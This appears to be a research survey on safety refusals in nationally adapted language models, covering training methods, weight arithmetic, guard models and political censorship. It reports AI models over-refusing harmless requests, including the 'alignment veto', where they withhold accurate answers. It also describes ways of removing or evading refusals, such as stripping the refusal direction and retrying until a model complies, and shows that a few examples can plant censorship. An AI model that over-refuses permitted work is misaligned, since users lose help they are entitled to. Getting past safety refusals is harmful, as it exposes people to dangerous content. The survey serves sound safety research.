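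Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to refuse in Hausa. When asked how to steal candles, the version trained on 3,000 examples told the user not to and warned of legal consequences. But it also refused four in ten harmless prompts, including a question about the name of Kano's traditional ruler. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected machine translations reduced false refusals and improved the Hausa. A team with few translators may therefore benefit from uncorrected translations, though the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of having three times as much data.

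On every measure in the table, both DPO versions are close to the untuned model. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from the fall in false refusals to 11.0 percent that DPO made refusals more precise, but their sample answers suggest otherwise. After DPO, the model again responded to the candle request with confused text about the shop, and it answered a question about a Hausa food in Chinese, as the untuned model had. Preference training may have undone the earlier fine-tuning, or the DPO stage may have started from the wrong checkpoint.

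### Preference training and the need for harmless requests

Lim and colleagues made a more informative comparison of training methods in their study of SEA-LION v2.1 and toxic Singlish. They used 21 templates to turn texts from a Singaporean forum and Reddit into prompts a user might send. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts, using a list of harmful Singlish terms. They used SEA-LION's own answers as the bad answers to unsafe prompts and the good answers to safe ones.

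The three training methods learn from these examples in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning only imitates the good answers. The other two compare the model with a frozen copy of itself. For any answer a, let

r(a) = log( p(a) / p_ref(a) )

This number is 0 at the start of training and rises as the model becomes more likely than the copy to give that answer. DPO widens the gap between r for the preferred answer and r for the rejected one, so it needs both answers to the same request. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses, needs only one answer with a label of good or bad. Its loss is

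- for a good answer: λ · [ 1 − σ( β · (r(a) − z) ) ]
- for a bad answer: λ · [ 1 − σ( β · (z − r(a)) ) ]

Here σ and β are the same as in the earlier DPO formula, z measures how far the whole model has moved from the frozen copy, and λ sets the weight of good or bad examples. Suppose that λ, β and z are all 1 and an answer has an r of 3. If the answer is good, the loss is 1 − σ(2), or about 0.12, so little is left to correct. If it is bad, the loss is 1 − σ(−2), or about 0.88, and training pushes its probability down.

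The team trained each model on 25,000 examples with LoRA. They then tested it on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe held-out prompts, using one classifier to detect toxicity and another to detect refusals.

| Model | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| SEA-LION v2.1 | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
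| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Supervised, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

Lim and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO. They report a 99 percent reduction in toxicity in their abstract, but a fall from 50.5 to 8.7 percent is a reduction of about 83 percent. Much of the remaining toxicity may be measurement error. The model trained this way refused all but 0.4 percent of unsafe prompts, so one classifier counted as refusals nearly all the answers that the other labeled toxic.

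The high rates of over-refusal come mainly from the training data. DPO could use only the unsafe prompts, because the safe ones had just one answer each. The preferred answer in every pair was a refusal, so a model could do well by refusing everything. When the team restricted KTO to the same unsafe prompts, the resulting model also refused many safe ones. Supervised fine-tuning caused almost no over-refusal when the data included safe prompts, but it caused a great deal in the Hausa study, where all the training examples came from harm categories.

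The safe prompts were mostly ordinary forum texts, so refusals may be more common for harmless requests that sound alarming. The recommended model lost little general ability, scoring on average 2.9 percent lower than SEA-LION on a set of standard benchmarks. Lim and colleagues also modified KTO to make training more stable. The modified version performed about as well on unsafe prompts, but the model trained with it after supervised fine-tuning refused 4.1 percent of safe ones.

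Most of the refusals in this experiment were new rather than restored. Llama 3 refused only 15.6 percent of the unsafe Singlish prompts, and SEA-LION refused 9.3 percent. Even if adaptation caused that whole difference, restoring SEA-LION's lost refusals would have left about 84 percent of the prompts unrefused.

### Templates that supply both kinds of example

A small team can rarely write thousands of matched harmful and harmless requests by hand, and many language models refuse to translate harmful ones. The template method that Neuwinger and colleagues used to build their test avoids these refusals because the model translates only harmless text with a blank in it. They used Google's Gemma 4 31B to make and fill the templates and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to check the results.

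Each English request gets a main template and two paraphrases in every language, and the model fills each one with up to five different harmful terms, producing up to 15 harmful requests per language. Some of the harmless counterparts are safe to answer in full, while others need a useful answer that leaves out dangerous details. The team turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million prompts in 44 languages and released the prompts under a permissive license.

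The team fine-tuned each model for one epoch on a mix of refusals, answers to harmless twins and general instructions, then applied DPO to pairs drawn from the fine-tuned model's own answers. They tested the models on translations of a separate set of 200 harmful requests. The table gives rates before training and after both stages. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and higher scores are better.

| Starting model | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusals of harmless twins | Refusals on OR-Bench | GSM8K score |
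|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, pretrained | 14.2% → 1.5% | 1.6% → 7.7% | 2.1% → 23.7% | 49.9 → 46.9 |
| Apertus-8B, instruction-tuned | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 34.6% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 38.4% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, instruction-tuned | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 49.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 24.8% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

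After this training, the pretrained Apertus model had a lower compliance rate than the project's own instruction-tuned release had before it. A team can evidently add refusals to a pretrained checkpoint this way, without starting from a model that already had them. The training also corrected the main fault of Apertus 1.5, which was that it often refused the harmless counterparts of harmful requests.

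Fine-tuning raised Olmo's refusals of harmless twins from 2.7 to 28.4 percent, and DPO lowered them only to 19.8 percent. Llama refused hardly more twins than before but five times as many OR-Bench prompts. Even allowing for the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, this suggests that Llama learned to recognize harmless requests built like those in its training data better than harmless requests in general. A team that trains on templates should therefore test over-refusal on requests from another source.

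DPO generally reduced over-refusal in this study but increased it in the Singlish study. One likely reason is that Neuwinger and colleagues first trained the model on both harmless and harmful requests, then used its own answers for DPO. Performance in mathematics fell sharply for Llama and the instruction-tuned Apertus-8B. The researchers suspect that their general instruction data was part of the cause, so a national team would do better to mix in the data it already uses for instruction training.

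The HarmBench-based test covers 60 languages and the training data covers 44, so at least 16 tested languages had no training examples. Neuwinger and colleagues report that safety improved nearly as much in those languages as in the others. This is encouraging for projects in smaller languages, but models scored the answers, and human reviewers checked prompts in only 11 languages.

### How far refusals carry over from one language

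In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested more directly whether refusals taught in one language work in another. They used 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Both models complied with most harmful requests, so teaching them to refuse resembles repairing refusals that adaptation has destroyed.

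The researchers built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. They trained the models with DPO on different combinations of languages, using 2,889 examples per language, and tested them on 1,400 requests per language. In the table, the first rate in each pair is the average for English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The second is the average for Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which the researchers class as low-resource.

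| Training | Harmful answers, 8B model | Harmful answers, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model, for comparison | 2.0% / 18.5% | 1.6% / 4.4% |
| Refusals removed | 59.8% / 59.0% | 67.2% / 68.7% |
| DPO in English only | 1.8% / 3.3% | 1.2% / 9.1% |
| DPO in the six high-resource languages | 2.6% / 3.9% | 0.6% / 5.2% |
| DPO in all languages except English | 1.4% / 2.9% | 1.2% / 2.9% |
| DPO in all 12 languages | 1.1% / 6.0% | 0.2% / 0.8% |

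Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 19.8 percent of requests in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak. Training in all 12 languages worked much better, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so the extra data may account for part of the difference.

The smaller model, which is closer in size to most national models, did better in the low-resource languages after English-only training than after training in all 12 languages. After English-only training, however, the share of answers in the user's own language dropped by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language still withholds the harmful content, but it is of little use to someone who can't read it.

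Training only in a small local language had the opposite weakness. After training only in Latvian, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 8.1 percent of Latvian requests but 35.0 percent of English ones. A national team that writes all its refusals in the local language could leave its model much less safe in English. Adding English examples guards against this and costs almost nothing.

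Training on RefusEU hardly changed general knowledge scores. But every RefusEU example pairs a harmful request with a preferred refusal, the same arrangement that made a DPO-trained model refuse 69.4 percent of safe prompts in Singlish. The tests of knowledge, fluency and correctness didn't directly measure over-refusal, though correctness fell, most of all in the low-resource languages. Anyone who trains on RefusEU should add harmless requests and count how many the model refuses.

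### Adding and subtracting weights

If a model has lost refusals that a related model still has, a team can try to put them back without training the adapted model again. Krasnodębska and colleagues credit Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) with a method that adds a "safety vector" to the weights of a fine-tuned model. In a simple form, the calculation is

repaired weights = adapted weights + k · (safe weights − unsafe weights)

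The safe model can be the parent's chat version, and the unsafe one can be a copy that the team has trained to stop refusing. Lee and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples for this training. Subtracting one model from the other cancels most of what they share, such as grammar and general knowledge. This leaves mainly the change that affected refusals, and k controls how much of it the team adds.

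Suppose that a model has only two weights. The safe version has (6, 3) and the unsafe version has (2, 1), so the safety vector is (4, 2). Language training has moved the adapted model from the parent's (6, 3) to (3, 5). Suppose also that a model refuses reliably when its first weight is at least 5, and writes the local language well when its second weight is between 4 and 6. With k = 0.5, the repaired model is

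(3, 5) + 0.5 · (4, 2) = (5, 6)

The model refuses reliably and can still write the language. But with k = 1, the result is (7, 7), and the model loses its command of the language. A real team would try several values of k and test each for refusals, over-refusal and language quality. The method requires only one short training run, to produce the unsafe copy.

The method requires all three models to have the same architecture, and if the project has added tokens for a local script, some of the weight tables no longer match in size. It can also fail if long continued pretraining has changed the rest of the network so much that the old difference no longer produces refusals. The vector also can't add safety behavior that the safe model lacks, so if the parent refuses in English but complies in Tajik, adding its safety vector is unlikely to produce good refusals in Tajik.

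A team can also add the vector to a model built from a pretrained checkpoint, since that model shares an ancestor with the company's chat model. The result is less certain, because the chat model's refusals may depend on other post-training that the adapted model never received. Merging in the whole chat model, as Ng and colleagues did for SEA-LION, transfers more of that post-training, along with more of the original model's behavior in other languages.

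A safety vector might work on national models. Poppi and colleagues disabled a parent model's refusals with weight changes that also worked on adapted models, so weight changes that add refusals may work after adaptation too. That result doesn't cover adding a safety vector, so a team would have to test the model's refusals itself after adding one.

### A guard model around an unchanged model

A team that can't retrain its model, or wants protection while it prepares training data, can use a guard model to check each request and answer. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) presents guard models for Southeast Asia with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, covering Burmese, English, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

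The researchers generated the training data with language models instead of translating an English dataset. For each example they chose a country, one of 53 cultural topics, a type of prompt and a target safety level. One model wrote guidelines for the example, as a project manager would for human annotators. Another wrote the prompt in the role of a person of a certain age and sex from that country. The country matters because neighboring countries share customs that differ in sensitive ways. For example, Buddhist bathing rituals come at the start of the Songkran festival in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand. Four different models wrote the answers.

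A model scored each example ten times, reasoning about it each time, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful) in steps of 0.25. The average decided the label, and anything above 0.66 counted as harmful. The team then removed examples that a crude word-counting classifier could already label with confidence, since a guard might learn to react to those words alone. This left 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked 100 examples each and found 8.2 percent of them poor in both writing and labels. Most of the poor ones were in Burmese.

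The team compared the guards by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones across all cutoffs. A perfect guard scores 100. In the table, "cultural" refers to a test of Southeast Asian topics and "general" to tests of common harms.

| Guard model | Cultural requests | Cultural answers | General requests | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
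| SEA-Guard 12B | 80.0 | 74.3 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| SEA-Guard 4B | 79.4 | 71.6 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 74.6 | 72.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 78.0 | 60.5 | 90.0 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 73.1 | 66.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |

SEA-Guard's advantage is clearest on cultural requests, where the small version is nearly as good as the large one. But the 12-billion-parameter guard scored below its average on requests to write about cultural topics in regional languages, at 61.7, which was still well above Qwen3Guard's 47.6. All the guards had trouble with sensitive material that is neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Tasawong and colleagues built the cultural test themselves in earlier work, so an independent test would be useful.

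Building such a guard took a great deal of computing, but running one takes little. At two bytes per parameter, the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 gigabytes of memory. The guard doesn't affect the main model's language ability, but it makes the service less useful when it blocks harmless requests. Operators have to choose the cutoff, and a stricter one blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The published scores don't show how many harmless requests a given cutoff would block, so each service has to measure that.

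SEA-Guard doesn't cover Khmer, Lao or the region's hundreds of smaller languages. It also leaves out Javanese and Sundanese, which Sahabat-AI supports. The choice is even narrower in Africa, where nearly half the guards that Azime and colleagues tested did little better than chance.

A guard also doesn't protect people who use a downloaded copy of the main model without it, and a small company may install such a copy without knowing that the developer relied on a guard. A determined attacker can remove trained refusals, as people have done by removing the refusal direction from Llama models, but these refusals still protect users when a company installs the model unchanged.

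### Which repair fits which gap

A team should first check that the model can answer harmless requests in the local language. If it can't, as with the untuned Hausa model, the team has to train it in that language first. Until then, the team can't tell which of these gaps the model has.

| Gap | Repair to try | Closest evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in adaptation | A safety vector if the architecture and vocabulary still match; otherwise training on refusals and harmless requests | Krasnodębska and colleagues, who restored deliberately removed refusals with DPO | Damage to the new language, or over-refusal |
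| Never trained | Supervised fine-tuning on refusals and harmless requests, then preference training | Neuwinger and colleagues, on the pretrained Apertus model | Over-refusal of requests unlike the training data |
| Works only in English | Harmful requests and harmless twins in the local language, with some English examples | Lim and colleagues, on Singlish; Neuwinger and colleagues, on 44 languages | Weak refusals in English if all examples are local |
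| Local harm | Examples written by local people, plus a regional guard for hosted services | Azmi and colleagues, on Indonesian topics; Tasawong and colleagues, on guards | Missing languages, and no guard on downloaded copies |

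## Which refusals a national model needs

Adding or restoring refusals takes effort that a small team could spend on something else, so it is worthwhile only if the missing refusals lead to harm. Inherited refusals are also worth keeping only if they prevent harm.

### The argument from marginal harm

There is a serious argument that a national model's missing refusals hardly matter:

1. Anyone determined to do harm can use a strong open model whose refusals are missing or easy to remove.
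2. National models are weaker than the best open models, so such a person has little reason to choose one.
3. A national model's refusals therefore prevent little harm.

The evidence for the first premise is good. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some cyber tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. A wrongdoer who needs text in a smaller language can also use a general-purpose model. In Azime and colleagues' test, the general-purpose Gemma 4 31B wrote African languages about as well as a smaller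 Qwen model adapted to them.

But the argument considers only determined wrongdoers. For any group of users, the harm that refusals prevent is roughly

prevented harm = N · s · h

The harm that refusals prevent is N × s × h, where N is the number of harmful requests the model refuses, s is the share of cases in which the person gives up instead of getting the help elsewhere, and h is the average harm an answer would have done. Suppose that determined wrongdoers send 1,000 such requests and give up in 1 percent of cases, while ordinary users send 50,000 and give up in half. The refusals then prevent 10 harmful outcomes in the first group and 25,000 in the second. Answers to the wrongdoers would have to be 2,500 times as harmful on average for refusals to prevent equal harm in the two groups.

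The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the real value of s for ordinary users. If most of them would ask another chatbot that complies, the skeptic is right about them too.

### Harm without an attack

An ordinary user might ask for a way to hurt himself, a post urging neighbors to drive out a minority, or a reason to stop taking insulin. He can ask for any of these directly, without a jailbreak, and if he asks on impulse, he may not look for an uncensored model after a refusal. Adapted models fail even on direct requests, as all four regional models sometimes did in Azmi and colleagues' Indonesian test.

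Even a weak model can do damage by writing a false rumor about a polling station, which takes much less skill than breaking into a computer network. A national model may also write the rumor better in the local language than the model it was built from could.

Refusals are only part of the remedy. A model that gives someone the wrong voting date has failed, even though the question was harmless. When Azmi and colleagues trained Sailor2 on safe answers, its misinformation fell much less than its help with crime. A safe answer to a question about self-harm should withhold the method and also say where to find help.

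### Parent models are getting stronger

The second premise, that national models are weak, depends on which parent models they use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, released eight months earlier, though the margins of error overlap.

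AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and its simulated networks had no active defenders. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber skills at 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

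Most national models are further behind than this because their teams adapt smaller models, which takes time. Some projects use much larger models. Rakuten lists 671 billion parameters for its Japanese model Rakuten AI 3.0 and credits "the open-source community" without naming a parent model. The news site Coinlive reports that the model received state support for computing and that its configuration file contains the label "deepseek_v3", which suggests that its parent is the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.

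As parent models get stronger, an ordinary user acting on impulse can get more from the national models built on them, so old test results will understate the harm a new version could do. Refusals don't become a better defense against determined attackers, though, who can download the parent model itself.

### National models in public services

South Korea has the most ambitious plan to offer such models to the public. Its science ministry chose three consortiums, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to provide free AI services to every citizen, according to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*. The ministry expects a full launch by the end of 2026, after beta tests. Stan (2026) reports in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* that at least half of the service must run on domestic models and that the program runs through 2030.

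SK Telecom plans to let its assistant issue 83 kinds of official certificate, give health recommendations based on a user's records and book doctor's appointments, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *Jižní Korea jde proti proudu, slíbila AI zdarma pro každého občana*. The Straits Times' *South Korea to launch free home-grown AI chatbot in 2026* reports that the government also wants personal agents that help with learning, investments and retirement planning from 2027. The ministry doesn't count a fine-tuned foreign model as sovereign, so Korean developers will probably have to train many of the refusals themselves.

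Nik Kairinos, who runs a company that tests AI services, told TechRadar that citizens will not have chosen their provider and that many won't know which one they are using. Someone who opens the state's assistant to claim a benefit has not compared models and picked the one that serves them best, though the argument from marginal harm assumes that people do this.

Since late 2025, the Polish government's mObywatel app has included an assistant built on the Polish model PLLuM. It explains official procedures using state websites and has no access to users' personal data. These limits reduce the harm a missing refusal could do. Ukraine was still developing its own model for state services in March 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Як Україна будує власну мовну модель та навіщо їй свій ChatGPT*.

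None of this coverage describes a national model harming a user. That is weak evidence of safety, because the Korean service is new, the Polish one is narrow, and bad advice in a private chat seldom becomes news. Incident databases would be a better source than launch reports. For now, the case for refusals in these services is based on test results and on who the users are, since no harm has been documented.

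### Refusals that block accurate answers

Few people would object to a national model inheriting refusals about explosives. Other inherited refusals concern subjects on which the model's users and the parent model's developers may disagree. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues studied these in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), earlier titled *The Alignment Veto*. They asked 26 models 864 questions from two large opinion surveys and compared the answers with 1.53 million responses from people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as gender equality, religious tolerance and the acceptance of gay people, and 47 as benign.

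The team scored each answer by its distance from the national average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − people's average| / range of the scale

If people average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, the score is 1 − 1.4/3, or about 0.53. When a model refused, the team looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the four answers just before refusing. If these were 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for answers 1 to 4, the expected answer would be 3.3 and the score about 0.97, so the model would have refused even though its probabilities implied an accurate answer.

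Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of the benign ones. On sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld when they refused scored 0.718 on average, while the answers they gave scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues call this withholding of available answers the "alignment veto". One OLMo model's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3 to 35.7 percent over successive stages of post-training, but its answers did not become less accurate.

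Models refused less often and gave better answers when asked how an average person from a country would respond than when asked to imagine being that person. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish reduced refusals when the model had to imagine being the person, but increased them when it was asked about an average person. Using the local language also lowered accuracy by 0.05 on average, which the team acknowledges could be due to weaker language ability. In Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of the questions, compared with 46.5 percent in English.

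The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and the average difference did not reappear on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. An experiment on the refusal direction gives stronger evidence. Changing the direction's strength moved the refusal rate from 0 to 100 percent, and when the direction was removed, a model gave the answer its probabilities had favored.

Models answered most questions about gender equality readily but inaccurately. Removing refusals would not fix those answers, so the models also need better data on those subjects. The refusal problem is also not always inherited from a base model. ALLaM, an Arabic model that its developers trained from scratch, had the largest gap between refusals of sensitive and benign questions, at 37.6 points.

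A national team can reasonably drop refusals to answer questions such as what most Algerians think about divorce. Telling a student this doesn't endorse the majority's view or help anyone commit a crime. But a model shouldn't use majority opinion as a guide for advising an individual, and the study gives no reason to relax refusals of harmful requests.

### Political refusals from Chinese parents

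Many national projects build on Qwen or other Chinese models, which may refuse requests for political reasons. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were also more likely to refuse to help mobilize people, even for a peaceful event in support of the government. The team argues that restrictions in a model's weights carry over to every copy and fine-tuned version, but did not test this on adapted models.

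In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (2025), Ito and Takaguchi asked 25 models 300 questions from a Chinese safety test and searched the answers for phrases that refuse or hedge.

| Models | Number | Refused or hedged, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% | 0–67.0% |
| Japanese, built on Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0–35.7% |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0–21.3% |

Two of the Japanese models never refused or hedged, while the other two did so on 11.0 and 35.7 percent of the questions. Adaptation evidently doesn't always preserve political refusals. One reason could be that some of the models started from pretrained checkpoints. Ito and Takaguchi withhold the models' names, so outsiders can't check this or match each model with its parent. They also asked the questions in Chinese, which few Japanese users would do.

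Some of the counted refusals were reasonable. One question asks how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a Llama model refused or hedged more often than three of the four Japanese ones. Counting refusals can also miss political content in the answers. One Japanese model answered a question about Taiwan by saying the island is an inseparable part of China and citing China's constitution.

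In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested whether such behavior passes from one model to another. They collected about 10,000 English prompts that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 censored and three models from American companies did not flag as unsafe. Only 2.7 percent of R1's censored replies were open refusals, and the rest were stock statements favorable to China. Six smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers censored at most 0.3 percent of the same prompts, probably because the training data included few censored answers.

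The researchers then trained a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores stayed about the same. A national team that uses a Chinese model to write training data should filter the political answers, because a few dozen censored ones may be enough to transfer the behavior.

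Counting refusals will become less useful if newer models steer users toward a particular view instead of refusing. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that over three generations of Qwen models, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25 percent to zero while the answers moved closer to the Chinese government's account.

Censorship can also make a parent model look safer than it is. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of help with influence campaigns, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests about benign claims but only 18 percent of those about claims critical of China. A team that chose the parent with the lowest compliance rate could be selecting for censorship. The gap varied greatly between models and was under 10 percentage points for ten of the 19 tested.

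Political refusals may have little effect on everyday work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by models from Chinese providers, mostly on company documents that mentioned Chinese leaders. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), two non-Chinese models, YandexGPT and Mistral, also often declined to discuss political figures, sometimes because they lacked information about the person.

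A team that finds political refusals in its model can remove them without giving up the safety refusals. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a method that removed most of a Qwen model's political refusals and kept nearly all of its safety refusals.

### Three things called safety

Developers and governments use the word "safety" for aims that call for different refusals:

| Aim | Request a model might refuse | Whom the refusal protects |
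|---|---|---|
| Preventing serious harm | Instructions for a bomb or a fraud | Possible victims, including the user |
| Respecting local norms | A joke that mocks a religious custom | People the answer would insult or offend |
| Enforcing a government's limits on speech | A leaflet for a peaceful protest | The government |

China's rules combine all three. A third of the 2,100 questions in the test that Ito and Takaguchi used fall under the heading "socialist core values", which covers terrorism and incitement to violence as well as the overthrow of the socialist system. Another 540 questions concern discrimination. Under the national requirements of 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

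A Swiss or Indonesian team would use the same two rates, R and O, to check its model's refusals of harmful requests. A model can score well on both by withholding either bomb recipes or criticism of a ruling party. Readers need the list of requests to tell which, so a refusal rate published without it is weak evidence of safety.

### Who should set local norms

Refusals that prevent serious harm vary little between countries, and Naseh and colleagues treat near-universal refusal of a request as a sign that the refusal is of this kind. Local norms vary a great deal, and the best argument for letting each country choose the norms its model follows starts from the fact that developers elsewhere already choose them. In *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) argue that a few Western developers now decide what counts as harm, humor or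 a threat in languages such as Kannada and Amharic. These developers may not recognize an insult based on caste, and they don't live with the results. No choice of norms is neutral, so people who know the language and will use the model should make it. Mukherjee and Mathew propose that native speakers and cultural experts write explicit principles for training, which would also let others see which values the model follows.

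The objection is that "the country" usually means its government. Ministries fund many national models and buy their services, and a rule against offending public morals can easily expand to cover offending the president. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that this kind of control is hard to detect, because other people can notice that a post was deleted, but only the user sees a refusal. Following the average view in a country can also harm minorities, since a model that does so may treat a gay teenager's question about himself as an offense.

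Mukherjee and Mathew answer part of this by giving the authority to language communities, not states, but they don't explain who would speak for a community whose members disagree. A stronger reply is that leaving local norms to foreign companies would not stop a government that wants censorship, since Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 examples to add it to a model. The danger is a reason to make the rules public, let outsiders test them, and keep local norms from blocking facts or help for someone at risk.

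Outsiders can use the method of Liu, Yu and colleagues for such a test. They would ask the model for help with a peaceful march against a new tax, first in its own country and then in an invented one. If it refuses only the first request, the refusal probably enforces a political limit. The method works less well for subjects such as separatism, which Azmi and colleagues included in their Indonesian safety test. A refusal there might prevent violence or silence a peaceful movement, and people in the region may disagree with the national government about which.
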